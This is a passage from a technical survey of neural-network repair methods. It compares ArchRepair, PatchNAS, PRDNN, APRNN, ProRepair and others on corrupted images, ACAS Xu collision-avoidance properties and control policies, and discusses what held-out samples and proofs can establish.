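A neuron that is active on 60% of the failures and 20% of the successes scores 0.75. ArchRepair multiplies this score by a factor between 0 and 1 that grows with the distance between the neuron's average loss gradient and the network's average. It then selects the block with the most high-scoring neurons. In a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, this was the last of four blocks, which contained 24 of the 50 highest-scoring neurons. Repairing this block gave 88.3% accuracy on ordinary images, compared with 85.1% to 86.4% for the other blocks.

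ArchRepair next turns the block into a graph in which every layer's output can feed into every later layer. Each connection starts as a weighted blend of six candidate operations, including two kinds of convolution, two kinds of pooling, passing the features on unchanged, and no connection at all. If αₒ is the score of operation o, the connection computes

Σ softmax(α)ₒ × o(features)

Gradient descent can adjust the scores because the blend varies smoothly with them. The method alternates between updating the weights on one part of the data and updating the scores on another. At the end, it keeps the highest-scoring operation on each connection and trains the weights once more.

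Qi and colleagues repaired a ResNet-18 separately for each of the 15 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, a standard set of corrupted CIFAR-10 test images. Apricot, one of their baselines, moves the network's weights towards those of networks trained on subsets of the data.

| Corruption | Before repair | DeepRepair | Apricot | ArchRepair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 73.5% | 77.9% | 79.0% | 79.9% |
| Motion blur | 66.3% | 75.7% | 76.8% | 76.0% |
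| Gaussian noise | 61.5% | 75.2% | 76.9% | 77.5% |
| Contrast | 58.7% | 72.9% | 74.4% | 79.0% |
| JPEG compression | 78.8% | 77.7% | 75.8% | 78.0% |
| Average of all 15 | 69.2% | 75.6% | 77.0% | 77.8% |

ArchRepair had the best average, but it led Apricot by less than one point. Gains were again largest where the unrepaired network scored lowest. ArchRepair and three of the four methods that edit or retrain weights made the network worse on JPEG compression.

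The gains are hard to interpret because the network started with only 85.0% accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, whereas the ResNet-18 networks in the backdoor experiments of Ma and colleagues had about 94% before repair. When Qi and colleagues used ordinary images that the network misclassified instead of corrupted ones, ArchRepair raised ordinary accuracy to between 88.3% and 90.2%, depending on which of their results is used. The 6.3-point gain on fog may therefore be largely general improvement, but the gains of 16 points on Gaussian noise and 20 on contrast are too large for that explanation.

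It is also unclear how much the new structure contributes. In a preliminary experiment, adjusting only the weights of one block raised ordinary accuracy from 85.00% to 85.19%, far less than ArchRepair achieved. But that experiment used a different training procedure, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of changing the architecture.

All of these methods achieved much less on harder datasets. On the foggy version of Tiny-ImageNet, which has 64-pixel photographs in 200 classes, ArchRepair raised the accuracy of a ResNet-18 from 15.1% to 15.9%. It slightly lowered accuracy on shot noise and snow. Qi and colleagues report average robust accuracy on ImageNet-C for six networks. ArchRepair improved it by 1.1 to 3.1 points, DeepRepair by 1.2 to 2.5, and few-shot guided mix by 0.7 to 1.6. The highest accuracy after any repair was 36.2%, for an EfficientNet-B0 that started at 33.7%. A network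 with so many errors still needs replacing, or at least much more data than 1,000 failures.

These repairs are also slow. On CIFAR-10, running 100 epochs with a ResNet-18 took 18.6 hours for ArchRepair, 28.9 hours for few-shot guided mix and 51.8 hours for DeepRepair.

### Adding a patch to a frozen network

PatchNAS leaves the original network unchanged and adds a small network, the patch, that corrects its features when it seems likely to misclassify an image. REASSURE also switches a patch on and off, but its patch is active only within one linear region. PatchNAS learns when to switch, so its patch can act on new images.

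The method divides the network into stages, which are groups of layers that produce features of the same size. It attaches a small classifier, called a probe, to each stage and trains it on the original data. For a labelled image, it then estimates the Fisher information of the stage, which is the average over the stage's weights θ of

(∂ log p(y) / ∂θ)²

where p(y) is the probability that the probe assigns to the correct class. If the probe is confidently right, small changes to the weights hardly matter and the value is close to zero. A high value suggests that the stage is struggling with the image, and PatchNAS treats the stage with the highest value as the faulty one.

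At run time the correct class is unknown, so another small module, the gate, learns to predict these values from the features alone. If their sum exceeds a threshold, the patch K takes the input z of the stage with the highest predicted value and adds a correction to its output:

new output = stage(z) + K(z)

The gate separated failures from other images well. For most corruptions, it scored a randomly chosen failure above a randomly chosen success more than 90% of the time. The lowest figure was 80%, for brightness in one network.

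Fang and colleagues choose the patch's structure using unlabelled images from the place where the network is deployed. They train candidate structures on tasks whose answers come from the images themselves, such as predicting how far an image has been rotated, restoring its colours, or putting shuffled pieces back in order. They compare 200 candidates and keep the one that does best. They then train the patch on the labelled failures and on the training images that activate the gate.

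For CIFAR-10, this repair used 100 labelled failures, fewer than any other repair of a larger image classifier in this section. However, the search also used half of the corrupted images, without labels. The patch trained on only about 3% to 6% of the original data, but the operator needs all of it to train the probes and find the images that trigger the gate.

Fang and colleagues, like Ren and colleagues, measured accuracy only on held-out failures. The table shows averages over 15 types of corruption. The first three networks used CIFAR-10, and MobileNet-V2 used Tiny-ImageNet with 2,000 labelled failures.

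| Network | Few-shot guided mix | DeepRepair | PatchNAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| AllConvNet | 22.35% | 31.15% | 37.38% |
| Wide ResNet | 28.71% | 31.93% | 35.13% |
| DenseNet | 31.67% | 32.23% | 34.37% |
| MobileNet-V2 | 19.96% | – | 23.26% |

PatchNAS had the best average result on every network, but about two thirds of the failures remained. Its results varied by corruption. In AllConvNet, it corrected 58.5% of the failures from Gaussian noise, 37.8% from fog, 25.6% from motion blur and 15.4% from brightness. Few-shot guided mix did better on brightness, correcting 21.1%. Fang and colleagues note that changing the training images works well against some corruptions of this kind.

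Freezing the network protects most ordinary images, because the patch has no effect unless the gate opens. It also makes the repair easy to distribute. The parts added to the Wide ResNet have 0.17 million parameters, compared with 2.24 million in the network itself, so an operator could send different patches to cameras in snowy and rainy places. Most repairs took less than ten minutes, while many rival methods needed hours. PatchNAS can train the probes and run the search before any labelled failures arrive.

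### Does repairing one corruption help with others?

Repairing a network against fog should ideally also help it handle haze and snow, or at least not make it worse at them. There is little evidence on whether the provable methods achieve this. Ma and colleagues tested each repair only on the corruption it targeted, and Tao and colleagues tested other densities of fog only on the photographs used for the repair.

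To measure transfer to new images, Ren and colleagues took networks repaired for one mixture of operations and tested them on failures from three other mixtures. When the repair used only failures, few-shot guided mix recovered 21.9%, 22.5% and 22.3% of the failures from these mixtures, compared with 26.9% for the original mixture, so most of the benefit carried over. When the repair also used the training data, the figures were 23.1%, 21.1% and 18.9%, compared with 27.2%, so the extra data helped with the original mixture but not reliably with the others. All four mixtures draw on the same operations, which makes them more alike than fog and motion blur.

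In the broadest test, Qi and colleagues repaired a ResNet-18 for each corruption in turn and tested it on all the others. They report that the repaired networks were usually more accurate than the original on other corruptions and on clean images, and that repair against fog on Tiny-ImageNet also improved results on other corruptions. Their charts don't give exact values, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

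The cause of the apparent transfer from fog to other corruptions is also uncertain. Repairing the same networks with ordinary failures improved accuracy on many corruptions too, although the repair set contained no foggy or noisy images. Some of the apparent transfer is therefore probably general improvement from training an initially weak network again on its full training set.

A related problem is whether one repair can deal with several corruptions at once. Fang and colleagues tested PatchNAS on failures from mixed sets of corruptions:

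| Network | 2 types | 3 types | 4 types | All 15 types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AllConvNet | 40.5% | 39.3% | 37.1% | 36.9% |
| Wide ResNet | 35.7% | 34.4% | 31.6% | 30.3% |
| DenseNet | 39.3% | 37.9% | 38.0% | 38.4% |

In DenseNet, the patch worked almost as well on 15 types of corruption as on two. In the Wide ResNet, it lost more than five points when the number of types rose from two to 15, and on all 15 it did worse than three simpler methods. AugMix, which alters training images at random without using the failures, recovered 34.6%. In the same test, DeepRepair, which tries to learn one style from the failed images, recovered only 29.9%. Targeting the failures may be of little use when they have many different causes, since random alterations already cover a wide range.

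These mixtures do not test whether a repair transfers to new corruptions, because every corruption in the test was also used in the repair. A clearer experiment would repair one copy of a network with 100 foggy images and another with 100 ordinary failures, using the same method and training data, and then compare the two copies on snow, blur and noise. Only the difference between their results would be due to the fog.

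## Repairing collision-avoidance networks over whole input regions

An operator can only test a fog repair on sample images, but researchers can use a repair method to try to prove that a network obeys a safety property on every input the property covers. They usually test these repairs over whole input regions on ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft.

### The networks and Property 2

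ACAS Xu uses 45 small networks, one for each combination of the previous advisory and nine values of the time until the two aircraft reach the same height. Each has six hidden layers of 50 ReLU neurons and takes five inputs:

- ρ, the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder)
- θ, the direction of the intruder as seen from the drone
- ψ, the intruder's heading relative to the drone's
- v_own, the drone's speed
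- v_int, the intruder's speed

The outputs are scores for five advisories: clear of conflict (COC), weak left (WL), weak right (WR), strong left (SL) and strong right (SR). Unlike an ordinary classifier, the system picks the advisory with the lowest score.

Property 2 concerns an intruder that is far away and much slower than the drone. As Ma and colleagues word it, COC must then have the lowest score:

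f(x)_COC ≤ f(x)ⱼ for j = WL, WR, SL and SR

for every x = (ρ, θ, ψ, v_own, v_int) with ρ ≥ 55,947.691, v_own ≥ 1,145 and v_int ≤ 60

Distances are in feet and speeds in feet per second, so the intruder is at least 17 km away and moves at no more than 18 metres per second. The rule sets no condition on the two angles, so it applies to intruders in every direction. The thresholds and the normal limits of each input define a five-dimensional box. Ma and colleagues cite a count in which more than 30 of the 45 networks break the rule somewhere in this box.

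### Why correcting sampled violations is not enough

Violations can be so rare that random sampling finds few of them. Sotoudeh and Thakur worked with another ACAS Xu rule, Property 8, which one of the networks breaks. They drew more than 150,000 random points from ten two-dimensional slices of the input space that were known to contain violations, and the network broke the rule at only three points.

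Fine-tuning on the sample made the network worse. The fine-tuned network gave a forbidden answer at 181 of the sampled points, and at 650 of 5,466 other points where the original had been right. Fine-tuning only one layer and stopping early still left between 10 and 50 errors in the sample, even though it corrected all 5,466 held-out counterexamples when that layer was either of the last two. A network can therefore have a perfect generalisation rate on known violations and still break the rule elsewhere.

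Even if a repair corrects every chosen point, the inputs between them may fail. Tao and colleagues give a toy example in which every input from 1.5 to 3 must produce an output between 0 and 0.4. Repairing only the two ends of the interval gives a network that computes, for these inputs,

f′(x) = 0.367x − 0.2 − 0.5 ReLU(x − 2)

The outputs at the ends are 0.35 and 0.4, which the rule allows. But the output at x = 2 is 0.53, and the network breaks the rule from about x = 1.64 to almost x = 3, about 90% of the interval. The failure comes from the bend at x = 2, where a neuron switches on. If the output were a straight line across the interval, it could not exceed the larger of its two end values. PRDNN and APRNN both rely on this, but they handle the bends differently.

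### PRDNN and the corners of linear regions

PRDNN's activation channel keeps the boundaries between linear regions unchanged, so the repaired network is linear on the same pieces as the original. If a linear function maps every corner of a flat-sided piece into the allowed set, it maps the whole piece there. PRDNN therefore divides the specified input region along these boundaries, lists the corners of every piece, and solves the same linear program for them as for single inputs.

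In Sotoudeh and Thakur's own toy network, the output is −x between 0 and 1 and a constant −1 between 1 and 2. Suppose that every input from 0.5 to 1.5 must give an output from −0.8 to −0.4. The interval consists of two pieces, which meet at 1. The corners are 0.5, 1 and 1.5, but the point 1 counts twice because a two-channel network can jump there. With Δ₂, Δ₃ and Δ₄ as the same weight and bias changes as before, the requirements are:

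−0.8 ≤ −0.5 − 0.5Δ₂ ≤ −0.4 (at 0.5)

−0.8 ≤ −1 − Δ₂ ≤ −0.4 (at 1, from the left)

−0.8 ≤ −1 − Δ₂ + Δ₃ + Δ₄ ≤ −0.4 (at 1, from the right)

−0.8 ≤ −1 − 1.5Δ₂ + 1.5Δ₃ + Δ₄ ≤ −0.4 (at 1.5)

The published version leaves Δ₃ and Δ₄ out of the third line, which does not affect the solution. The first line requires Δ₂ to be at least −0.2 and the second requires it to be at most −0.2, so it must be −0.2. The other changes can stay at zero. The repaired output falls from −0.4 at x = 0.5 to −0.8 at x = 1, then rises to −0.7 at x = 1.5, so it stays within the limits at every input between x = 0.5 and x = 1.5.

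The same guarantee as in point repair now holds throughout the region. The difficulty is the number of pieces, which Sotoudeh and Thakur expect to grow roughly as mⁿ for a network with m neurons and a region with n dimensions. With the 300 hidden neurons of an ACAS Xu network, that is 90,000 pieces for two dimensions and 2.4 trillion for five.

Computing the pieces was practical only in one or two dimensions, so Sotoudeh and Thakur repaired the ten slices instead of the full region of Property 8. The repair took 21 seconds and succeeded only in the last layer; PRDNN proved that repairing any other layer could not work. The resulting guarantee covers infinitely many inputs, but the flat slices occupy none of the volume of the five-dimensional region. The repaired network kept the right answer at all 5,466 points where the original had been right. It also corrected 5,176 of the 5,466 counterexamples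 outside the repaired slices (94.7%), but still violates Property 8 at the other 290.

Property 8 also allows either of two advisories, a choice that a linear program can't encode. For each corner, Sotoudeh and Thakur required whichever of the two the original network ranked higher there. This is safe if all the corners of a piece get the same advisory. If two corners get different advisories, the network could still output a forbidden advisory halfway between them if that advisory is a close second at both.

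PRDNN can handle much larger inputs when the regions are one-dimensional. Sotoudeh and Thakur repaired a digit classifier on straight lines between clean images and their foggy versions. The table gives the results with 100 lines, which have 16,024 corners. Before repair, the network correctly classified 19.5% of the 10,000 foggy test images.

| Method | Gain on foggy test images (points) | Accuracy loss (points) | Time |
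|---|---|---|---|
| PRDNN, second layer | 42.9 | 2.4 | 10 min 56 s |
| PRDNN, third layer | 46.0 | 5.9 | 18 s |
| Fine-tuning, better setting | 60.0 | 3.2 | 2 s |
| Fine-tuning, worse setting | 37.7 | 31.4 | 3 s |

Well-tuned fine-tuning generalised better here, although it gives no guarantees about the lines. PRDNN had the advantage with only ten lines. Editing the second layer gained 30.7 points and lost 1.3, while the better fine-tuning setting gained 27.5 and lost 8.3.

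### APRNN and the corners of the box

APRNN returns an ordinary network, so its edits can move the bends. It pushes them out of the region by first requiring every neuron to have the same state, on or off, at all corners of the box. The network is then linear on the whole box, so constraining the output at the corners is enough.

In the toy example of Tao and colleagues, the first step changes the neuron that computed ReLU(x − 2) to ReLU(0.75x − 2.25), which outputs zero until x = 3. The second step edits the output layer so that f′(x) = 0.2x − 0.2 between x = 1.5 and x = 3. The output now rises linearly from 0.1 to 0.4, and no input in the interval breaks the rule.

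APRNN does not have to compute the linear regions, so it can work in more than two dimensions. But a box with d dimensions has 2ᵈ corners, or 32 in five dimensions and 65,536 in 16. According to Ma and colleagues, repairing one 16-dimensional box produced a linear program with more than a billion coefficients, which took over 10,000 seconds and 200 GB of memory to solve.

Requiring the network to be linear on the whole box is an even greater obstacle for Property 2, because no edited or later neuron could switch on or off as the intruder's direction changed through a full circle. APRNN therefore starts with the region manually divided into more than 500 smaller boxes, with about 16,000 corners in total. Each small box still needs a single on/off pattern, and one set of weights has to work for all the boxes.

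### ProRepair's loop

ProRepair avoids listing corners by computing bounds on the outputs, as PREPARED does, but it corrects violations by gradient descent instead of a linear program. It starts with the whole region as one box and repeats the following steps:

1. For each box and each requirement, a verifier computes a linear function that is never above the true margin. For Property 2, this gives wⱼ·x + bⱼ ≤ f(x)ⱼ − f(x)_COC for each of the four other advisories j.
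2. If the lowest value of this function in the box is zero or more, the requirement holds throughout the box. When every requirement holds in every box, the repair is complete.
3. In each remaining box, ProRepair adds up the linear functions of the unproven requirements and finds the corner where the sum is lowest. It runs the network on that input and keeps it if it is a real counterexample.
4. It cuts each remaining box in half, then corrects the counterexamples by point repair, using the feature boxes from its backdoor repairs. The loop then starts again with the edited network.

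Since the network's output is continuous, correcting a severe violation usually corrects some nearby inputs too. The proof doesn't depend on this, because the verifier rechecks every box after the edit.

The cuts are necessary because the bounds can be too loose to locate a violation. The network from Tao and colleagues' toy example, which is right at both ends of the interval and wrong in between, illustrates the problem:

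| Box | Highest output that the bound allows | Input where this occurs | Actual output there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 to 3 | 0.60 | 1.5 | 0.35 |
| 1.5 to 2.25 | 0.63 | 2.25 | 0.50 |
| 2.25 to 3 | 0.50 | 2.25 | 0.50 |

On the full interval, the bound gives x = 1.5 as a candidate counterexample, but the output there is within the limit of 0.4. At this stage, ProRepair has neither a proof nor a counterexample. After ProRepair splits the interval once, the bounds on both halves give x = 2.25, where the output violates the limit, so it now has a counterexample to repair.

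Cutting every dimension at once would turn a five-dimensional box into 32 boxes, so ProRepair cuts only the one with the highest refine score. For dimension i, with limits lᵢ and uᵢ, the score is

RSᵢ = (uᵢ − lᵢ) × Σ |wᵢ|

where the sum is over the unproven requirements and wᵢ is the slope of the linear function in that dimension. A wide dimension with a gentle slope can therefore come before a narrow one with a steep slope. If the angle θ has a width of 1 and a total slope of 0.2, it scores 0.2, while a speed with a width of 0.05 and a total slope of 3 scores only 0.15.

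Ma and colleagues prove that any network ProRepair returns satisfies the rule on the whole region, but not that ProRepair will return one. It stops without returning one if a point repair fails or the number of boxes exceeds 10,000.

### Thirty-six networks repaired

Ma and colleagues tested ProRepair and APRNN on 36 ACAS Xu networks, each with Property 2 over its full region. The bounds alone could not settle some hard cases, so they also used a complete verifier, which gives a definite answer given enough time. They ran it when the number of boxes reached 100 and again each time the number doubled.

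| | ProRepair | APRNN |
|---|---|---|
| Networks repaired | 36 of 36 | 8 of 36 |
| Time for a successful repair | 0.90 to 20.94 s | 19.66 to 26.05 s |
| Boxes | 22 to 445 | More than 500, set by hand |

ProRepair was also faster on each of the eight networks that APRNN repaired. A version of ProRepair that always cut the widest dimension repaired 34 networks in an average of 7.5 seconds, compared with 36 networks in 4.4 seconds for the version that used the refine score to choose where to cut.

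The proof covers the whole five-dimensional region, which is a large advance on PRDNN's ten slices. ProRepair's lead over other tools is less certain, because the comparison comes from its own developers and leaves out PREPARED, which Tao and Thakur published the year before.

### What the repair may have changed elsewhere

Ma and colleagues could not measure accuracy loss on these networks because no ACAS Xu training or test data is public. They report the number of boxes instead, which gives no information about the advisories outside the region.

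This gap is serious because a network that always outputs "clear of conflict" (COC) would satisfy Property 2 but never warn of a collision. ProRepair is unlikely to produce such a network, since it stops once it has a proof. But all the counterexamples push the network towards COC, and no part of the objective protects its output in situations where it should recommend a turn.

A partial substitute is to draw random inputs outside the region and compare the advisories before and after repair. Sotoudeh and Thakur did something similar with their 5,466 correct points, and the CARE experiments used 10,000. This test measures agreement with the original network, which is known to be faulty. It also gives all inputs equal weight, although a wrong advisory at close range matters much more than one at 15 km, and some combinations of inputs may hardly ever occur in flight.

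An operator could also use ProRepair to prove that a repair preserves some of the network's existing behaviour. ProRepair accepts several rules at once and returns a network only if it has verified them all, so the operator could include the other ACAS Xu rules that the network already satisfies. This might make a repair harder to find. Ma and colleagues repaired only Property 2.

### Regions around an image

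For image classifiers, the usual region is a small box around one image. The network must give the correct answer however an attacker changes the chosen pixels, as long as no pixel changes by more than a set radius. This requirement is called local robustness, and an input deliberately altered to violate it is an adversarial attack.

Ma and colleagues first compared ProRepair with APRNN on one image at a time. Both methods worked well on handwritten digits with a radius of 0.1 when fewer than ten pixels could change. When 16 pixels could change, APRNN failed in two of 20 attempts, took over 12,000 seconds on average and reduced accuracy by up to 20 points. ProRepair finished in under a second and preserved accuracy. On the colour photographs of CIFAR-10, APRNN handled up to nine dimensions.

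ProRepair went much further on CIFAR-10. These are its successes in 50 attempts with a radius of 2/255, or two brightness levels. The first row uses auto-LiRPA, its normal verifier, and the second uses interval bound propagation, which is cruder.

| Values that can change | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 | 100 | 120 | 140 | 160 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With auto-LiRPA | 50 | 50 | 49 | 49 | 48 | 48 | 41 | 41 |
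| With the cruder verifier | 49 | 46 | 39 | 22 | 11 | 6 | 1 | 0 |

The method can evidently repair only what its verifier can prove. After successful repairs with auto-LiRPA, accuracy averaged about 76.3% at every size, and each repair took around two seconds or less. But a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and an attacker could change only about 5% of them even in the largest of these boxes.

In a final test, all 784 pixels of a digit could each change by up to 0.001, and ProRepair succeeded in 49 of 50 attempts. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, neighbouring brightness levels in an ordinary 8-bit image are about 0.004 apart, so the original is the only 8-bit image in that region. The test shows that the algorithm can run in 784 dimensions, but the repair offers hardly any practical protection.

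*Patch Synthesis for Property Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Chi, Ma and colleagues, 2025) presents PatchPro, which specialises in local robustness. PatchPro keeps the original network and adds patch modules, each trained to correct all the inputs in the neighbourhood of a given image. It then uses formal verification to prove that the patched network is correct throughout that neighbourhood. REASSURE's patches each work inside only one linear region, but a neighbourhood can span many.

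PatchPro repaired every case in its developers' tests on several high-dimensional datasets. For an image outside the repaired neighbourhoods, a heuristic chooses which patch to apply. This may help against new attacks, but the proof does not cover such images.

### Whether the loop ever ends

ProRepair uses counterexample-guided repair, alternating between verification and repair. This loop might never end, because the region contains infinitely many inputs and each repair could leave another violation.

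Suppose a model has one adjustable number θ and outputs θ − x, and the rule requires an output of at least zero for every x from 0 to 1. The smallest safe value is θ = 1. The model starts at θ = 0, and each repair makes the smallest change that corrects all the counterexamples found so far. If the verifier always returns the worst violation, it returns x = 1, and a single repair is enough. If it may return any violation, it could return the point halfway between θ and 1 each time:

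θ = 0, 1/2, 3/4, 7/8, 15/16, …

The model never becomes safe, even though every repair succeeds. Requiring slightly more than the minimum at each step would end this particular loop, because the extra amounts would soon push θ above 1.

In 2023, Boetius and colleagues proved that counterexample-guided repair terminates for some simpler models, including linear regression, and disproved termination in a general setting. They left the question open for neural networks. In their experiments, common verifiers were suitable for repair, as were faster programs that search for violations but cannot prove there are none.

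An operator can always impose a limit, such as ProRepair's 10,000 boxes. This ensures that the program stops, but the network may not be repaired by then.

### A guarantee with a margin of error

BIRDNN, the tool from *Repairing Deep Neural Networks Based on Behavior Imitation*, provides a weaker guarantee in exchange for speed. It looks for inputs on which the network already behaves correctly and uses them as examples for the repair. The retraining version trains the network to imitate the closest correct behaviour on each faulty sample. The fine-tuning version compares how neurons behave on correct and faulty samples, then edits the neurons it estimates are most responsible for the faults. In its developers' tests on ACAS Xu, BIRDNN was much faster than earlier repair tools.

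For whole regions, BIRDNN claims a probably approximately correct repair. A guarantee of this kind says that, with high confidence, the network breaks the rule on at most a small share of the region. The simplest version comes from sampling. If the repaired network obeys the rule on n fresh random inputs, then with confidence 1 − δ the share of violations is at most

ε = ln(1/δ) / n

With 10,000 inputs and 99.9% confidence, ε is about 0.07%. The result holds for any network and any number of dimensions, so it avoids the problems that limit PRDNN and APRNN.

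Even a small share of violations may be too much for a safety rule. The unrepaired network in Sotoudeh and Thakur's experiment violated Property 8 at three of more than 150,000 random points. A random sample of 10,000 from the same slices would contain no violation about four times out of five, so the unrepaired network would usually pass the test. The share also depends on how the tester draws the inputs. If violations cluster around one type of encounter, the violation rate will be far higher than 0.07% for an aircraft that meets it often.

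### Repairing a controller without losing safe behaviour

Property 2 applies to each advisory separately. A control policy, such as the network that steers an underwater vehicle, also affects its own later inputs, because each action changes the vehicle's next position. A repair therefore has to account for the whole path from a starting state, since a slight change to one action can alter the rest of the path.

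Lu, Cleaveland and colleagues (2025), in *Repairing neural network-based control policies with safety preservation*, require repairs to preserve existing safe behaviour. Their method, ISAR, divides the possible starting states into regions, and a verifier identifies those from which every path provably completes the task. ISAR must keep all of these proofs valid while repairing as many failing regions as it can. A solution always exists because the original policy meets this condition, although it repairs nothing.

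ISAR gives each path a robustness score, which is zero or more if the path meets the specification and negative if it does not. It repairs one failing region at a time by searching for weights that maximise

average score in the failing region + λ × average of log(score) in the protected regions

It estimates both averages from sampled starting states. The logarithm acts as a barrier because it falls steeply as a protected path's score approaches zero. Its lower limit, for example −1,000, also applies to negative scores, for which the logarithm is undefined. A larger λ puts more weight on protection.

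The search uses simulated annealing, which changes the weights at random and keeps every improvement. It also keeps some changes that lower the objective, to escape poor local solutions. If a change lowers the objective by d, the search keeps it with probability exp(−d/τ), where the temperature τ falls during the search. The published formula has the wrong sign, which would make this probability greater than one. After the search, the verifier checks the new policy.

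Lu and colleagues compared ISAR with several other approaches, including reinforcement learning, imitation of a safe controller, and a shield that overrides unsafe actions during operation. They tested the methods on a simulated underwater vehicle and on mountain car, a standard task in which an underpowered car has to climb a hill. ISAR was the only method that kept every verified region. It repaired 81.4% of the failing regions in one task and 23.5% in the other. The introduction gives the higher figure for the underwater vehicle, but the abstract lists the tasks in the opposite order.

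Those percentages are weaker evidence than the protection result. During the search, ISAR counts a region as repaired if the policy succeeds from every sampled starting state, so the region may still contain failures. The final check can prove a region safe, but the verifier is incomplete and may fail to confirm some safe regions. ISAR therefore doesn't protect a region where the original policy was safe throughout but the verifier could not prove it, and a repair elsewhere could make that region unsafe.

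## How the repair targets for triggers, corruptions and safety rules compare

A repair to ACAS Xu is checked with a proof, while a repair against stickers or fog is checked with a test score. Better tools will not remove this difference, because the three kinds of failure have different repair targets.

### Three targets in the same notation

Let D₀ be the population of ordinary inputs that the network meets in use, and let T be the function that adds the trigger. The target for a backdoor is

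P(f′ misclassifies T(x)) ≤ ε, with x ~ D₀

Only x is random here. T stays the same, although the operator may have seen only its results. For a corruption, the type c and the severity s vary as well:

P(f′ misclassifies c(x, s)) ≤ ε, with x ~ D₀, c ~ C and s ~ S

C and S describe how often each type and severity occurs. Somebody has to choose them, and a camera on a Norwegian coast road needs different ones from a camera in Seville. A safety property has neither a distribution nor a tolerance:

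f′(x) ∈ Y for every x in the region R

This is close to requiring an error probability of exactly zero. An ordinary ReLU network is continuous, so if it breaks a rule such as Property 2 at one input, it also breaks the rule at all sufficiently close inputs in R. A random draw from R therefore has some chance of being a violation. But that chance may be one in a billion, so no tolerance above zero can replace the rule.

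| | Backdoor | Natural corruption | Safety rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| What generates the failures | One trigger, added to any ordinary input | Many types and severities, acting on any ordinary input | Faulty behaviour somewhere in a known region, perhaps with no common cause |
| What a few samples reveal | Much of the trigger's effect, if it is similar on every input | The effect of the sampled types and severities | Where some of the violations are |
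| What a method can prove | Correct answers on listed images | Correct answers on listed images, or on lines and small boxes around them | No violation anywhere in the region |
| What the operator has to estimate | Error rate on new triggered inputs, and ordinary accuracy | Error rate on new inputs, types and severities, and ordinary accuracy | Behaviour outside the region |

The three targets also differ in whether samples are scarce and why. Samples are not scarce for a safety rule, since a program can draw any number of inputs from R and the rule specifies the allowed outputs. For a backdoor, the operator mainly lacks T. If the trigger is a fixed patch, the operator can recover it by comparing one triggered image with its clean copy, then paste it onto every available labelled image. Fog can't be copied between images this way, because it hides distant objects more than near ones, and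 a single pair of photographs shows only one density over one scene.

Requiring a rule to hold "for every x" also makes the repair problem harder in a formal sense. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) considers whether changing at most k parameters can make a network obey a rule throughout a region. For networks with ReLU-like activations and parameters from a finite grid of values, this problem is in Σ₂ᵖ, a class of problems of the form "is there a choice that works against every challenge?" If the rule only has to hold on a finite list of inputs, the problem is in the lower class NP, because running the network on each input is enough to check a proposed repair.

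If the parameters can take any real value, region repair falls into another class. Repair tools often search over real values and then round the result. A proof about the unrounded network may not hold for the rounded one, so *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* recommends stating which of the two problems a tool solves.

### What fifty held-out samples can establish

Suppose a repaired network fails on a share p of the target population. The chance that it gets n independent samples all right is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after a test without failures:

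p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 50 samples, the bound is 5.8%. If the true rate were higher than that, a perfect score on 50 samples would occur less than one time in 20. One failure raises the bound considerably:

| Held-out samples | Upper bound, no failures | Upper bound, one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 9.1% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.5% |

The bounds in the first column are close to 3/n, so halving a bound takes twice as many samples. An operator who tolerates a failure rate of 5% needs at least 59 held-out samples, all of them correct.

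Most backdoor and corruption repairs score far below 100%. ProRepair's backdoor repairs, for example, have an average generalisation rate of 73%. If that is a repair's true rate, a test on 50 images will usually give a result between about 61% and 85%. A test of that size can distinguish a good repair from a useless one but can't rank two good ones.

The bound also covers only the kind of failure that the tester counts, so a bound on the attack success rate does not bound the rate of all misclassifications.

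### Why the repair set does not count

The calculation assumes that the network's weights were set before the samples were drawn, but a repair method searches for weights that give the right answers on the samples it has. A successful PRDNN repair, like a lookup table, gets every image in the repair set right, whatever the failure rate on other images. Sotoudeh and Thakur therefore measure generalisation on a set that resembles the repair set but shares no inputs with it.

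An operator with 100 triggered images therefore has to split them between repair and testing. Using all 100 for repair may produce a better network, but leaves none for testing how well the repair worked.

Held-out samples lose some of their value if the operator also uses them to choose between repairs, because with ten candidates, one is more likely to pass by luck. To keep the overall risk at 5%, each candidate must be tested at 0.5%, which raises the bound for 50 samples from 5.8% to 10.1%. The samples must also be independent, and fifty video frames of the same stop sign are closer to one sample than to fifty.

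### When the trigger or the weather changes

A sampling bound applies only to the population the samples were drawn from. *ProCerDCL* (2026) makes this explicit for a related problem, checking whether a network gives the same predictions after a compiler optimises it. The method draws random variations of an input and bounds how often the original and optimised networks disagree. The guarantee requires independent draws and holds only for the chosen distribution, which may not resemble the inputs the network receives in deployment. A larger radius of variation counts as a new distribution.

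For fog, suppose that all 50 held-out images show light fog and the network classifies every one correctly. If a fifth of the foggy images in service show thick fog, the test has no information about them, and the overall failure rate could be as high as

0.8 × 5.8% + 0.2 × 100% ≈ 25%

The operator could test each condition separately, but 15 types of corruption at five severities make 75 conditions, which would require 3,750 images at 50 per condition.

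A new trigger changes the population completely, because T is part of the target. A test on yellow squares gives no bound for a flower sticker, even if the same attacker planted both. A repair may still be likely to transfer between similar triggers, as it did when one image repaired a network against the same logo in several positions, but the bound does not guarantee this.

### Why no sample can establish a safety rule

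A large random test can miss rare failures, and if a task has few enough possible inputs, the chance of missing them can be calculated. *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* (2026) describes small Transformer networks for tasks such as counting and sorting symbols. The counting task has only 335,922 possible inputs, so a program can check them all. One network failed on 42 of them (0.0125%).

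A random test of 1,000 inputs would miss all 42 failures about 88% of the time, and one of 10,000 would miss them about 29% of the time. Finding at least one with 95% probability takes about 24,000 inputs. ACAS Xu takes five continuous variables as input, so no finite set of tests can cover every input, and any untested input could still fail.

All 42 failures were sequences in which one symbol occurred six or seven times, and the network failed on every sequence of seven identical symbols. A search aimed at extreme inputs would therefore find failures easily. Random sampling estimates the average failure rate, but such a search is better at finding the worst case.

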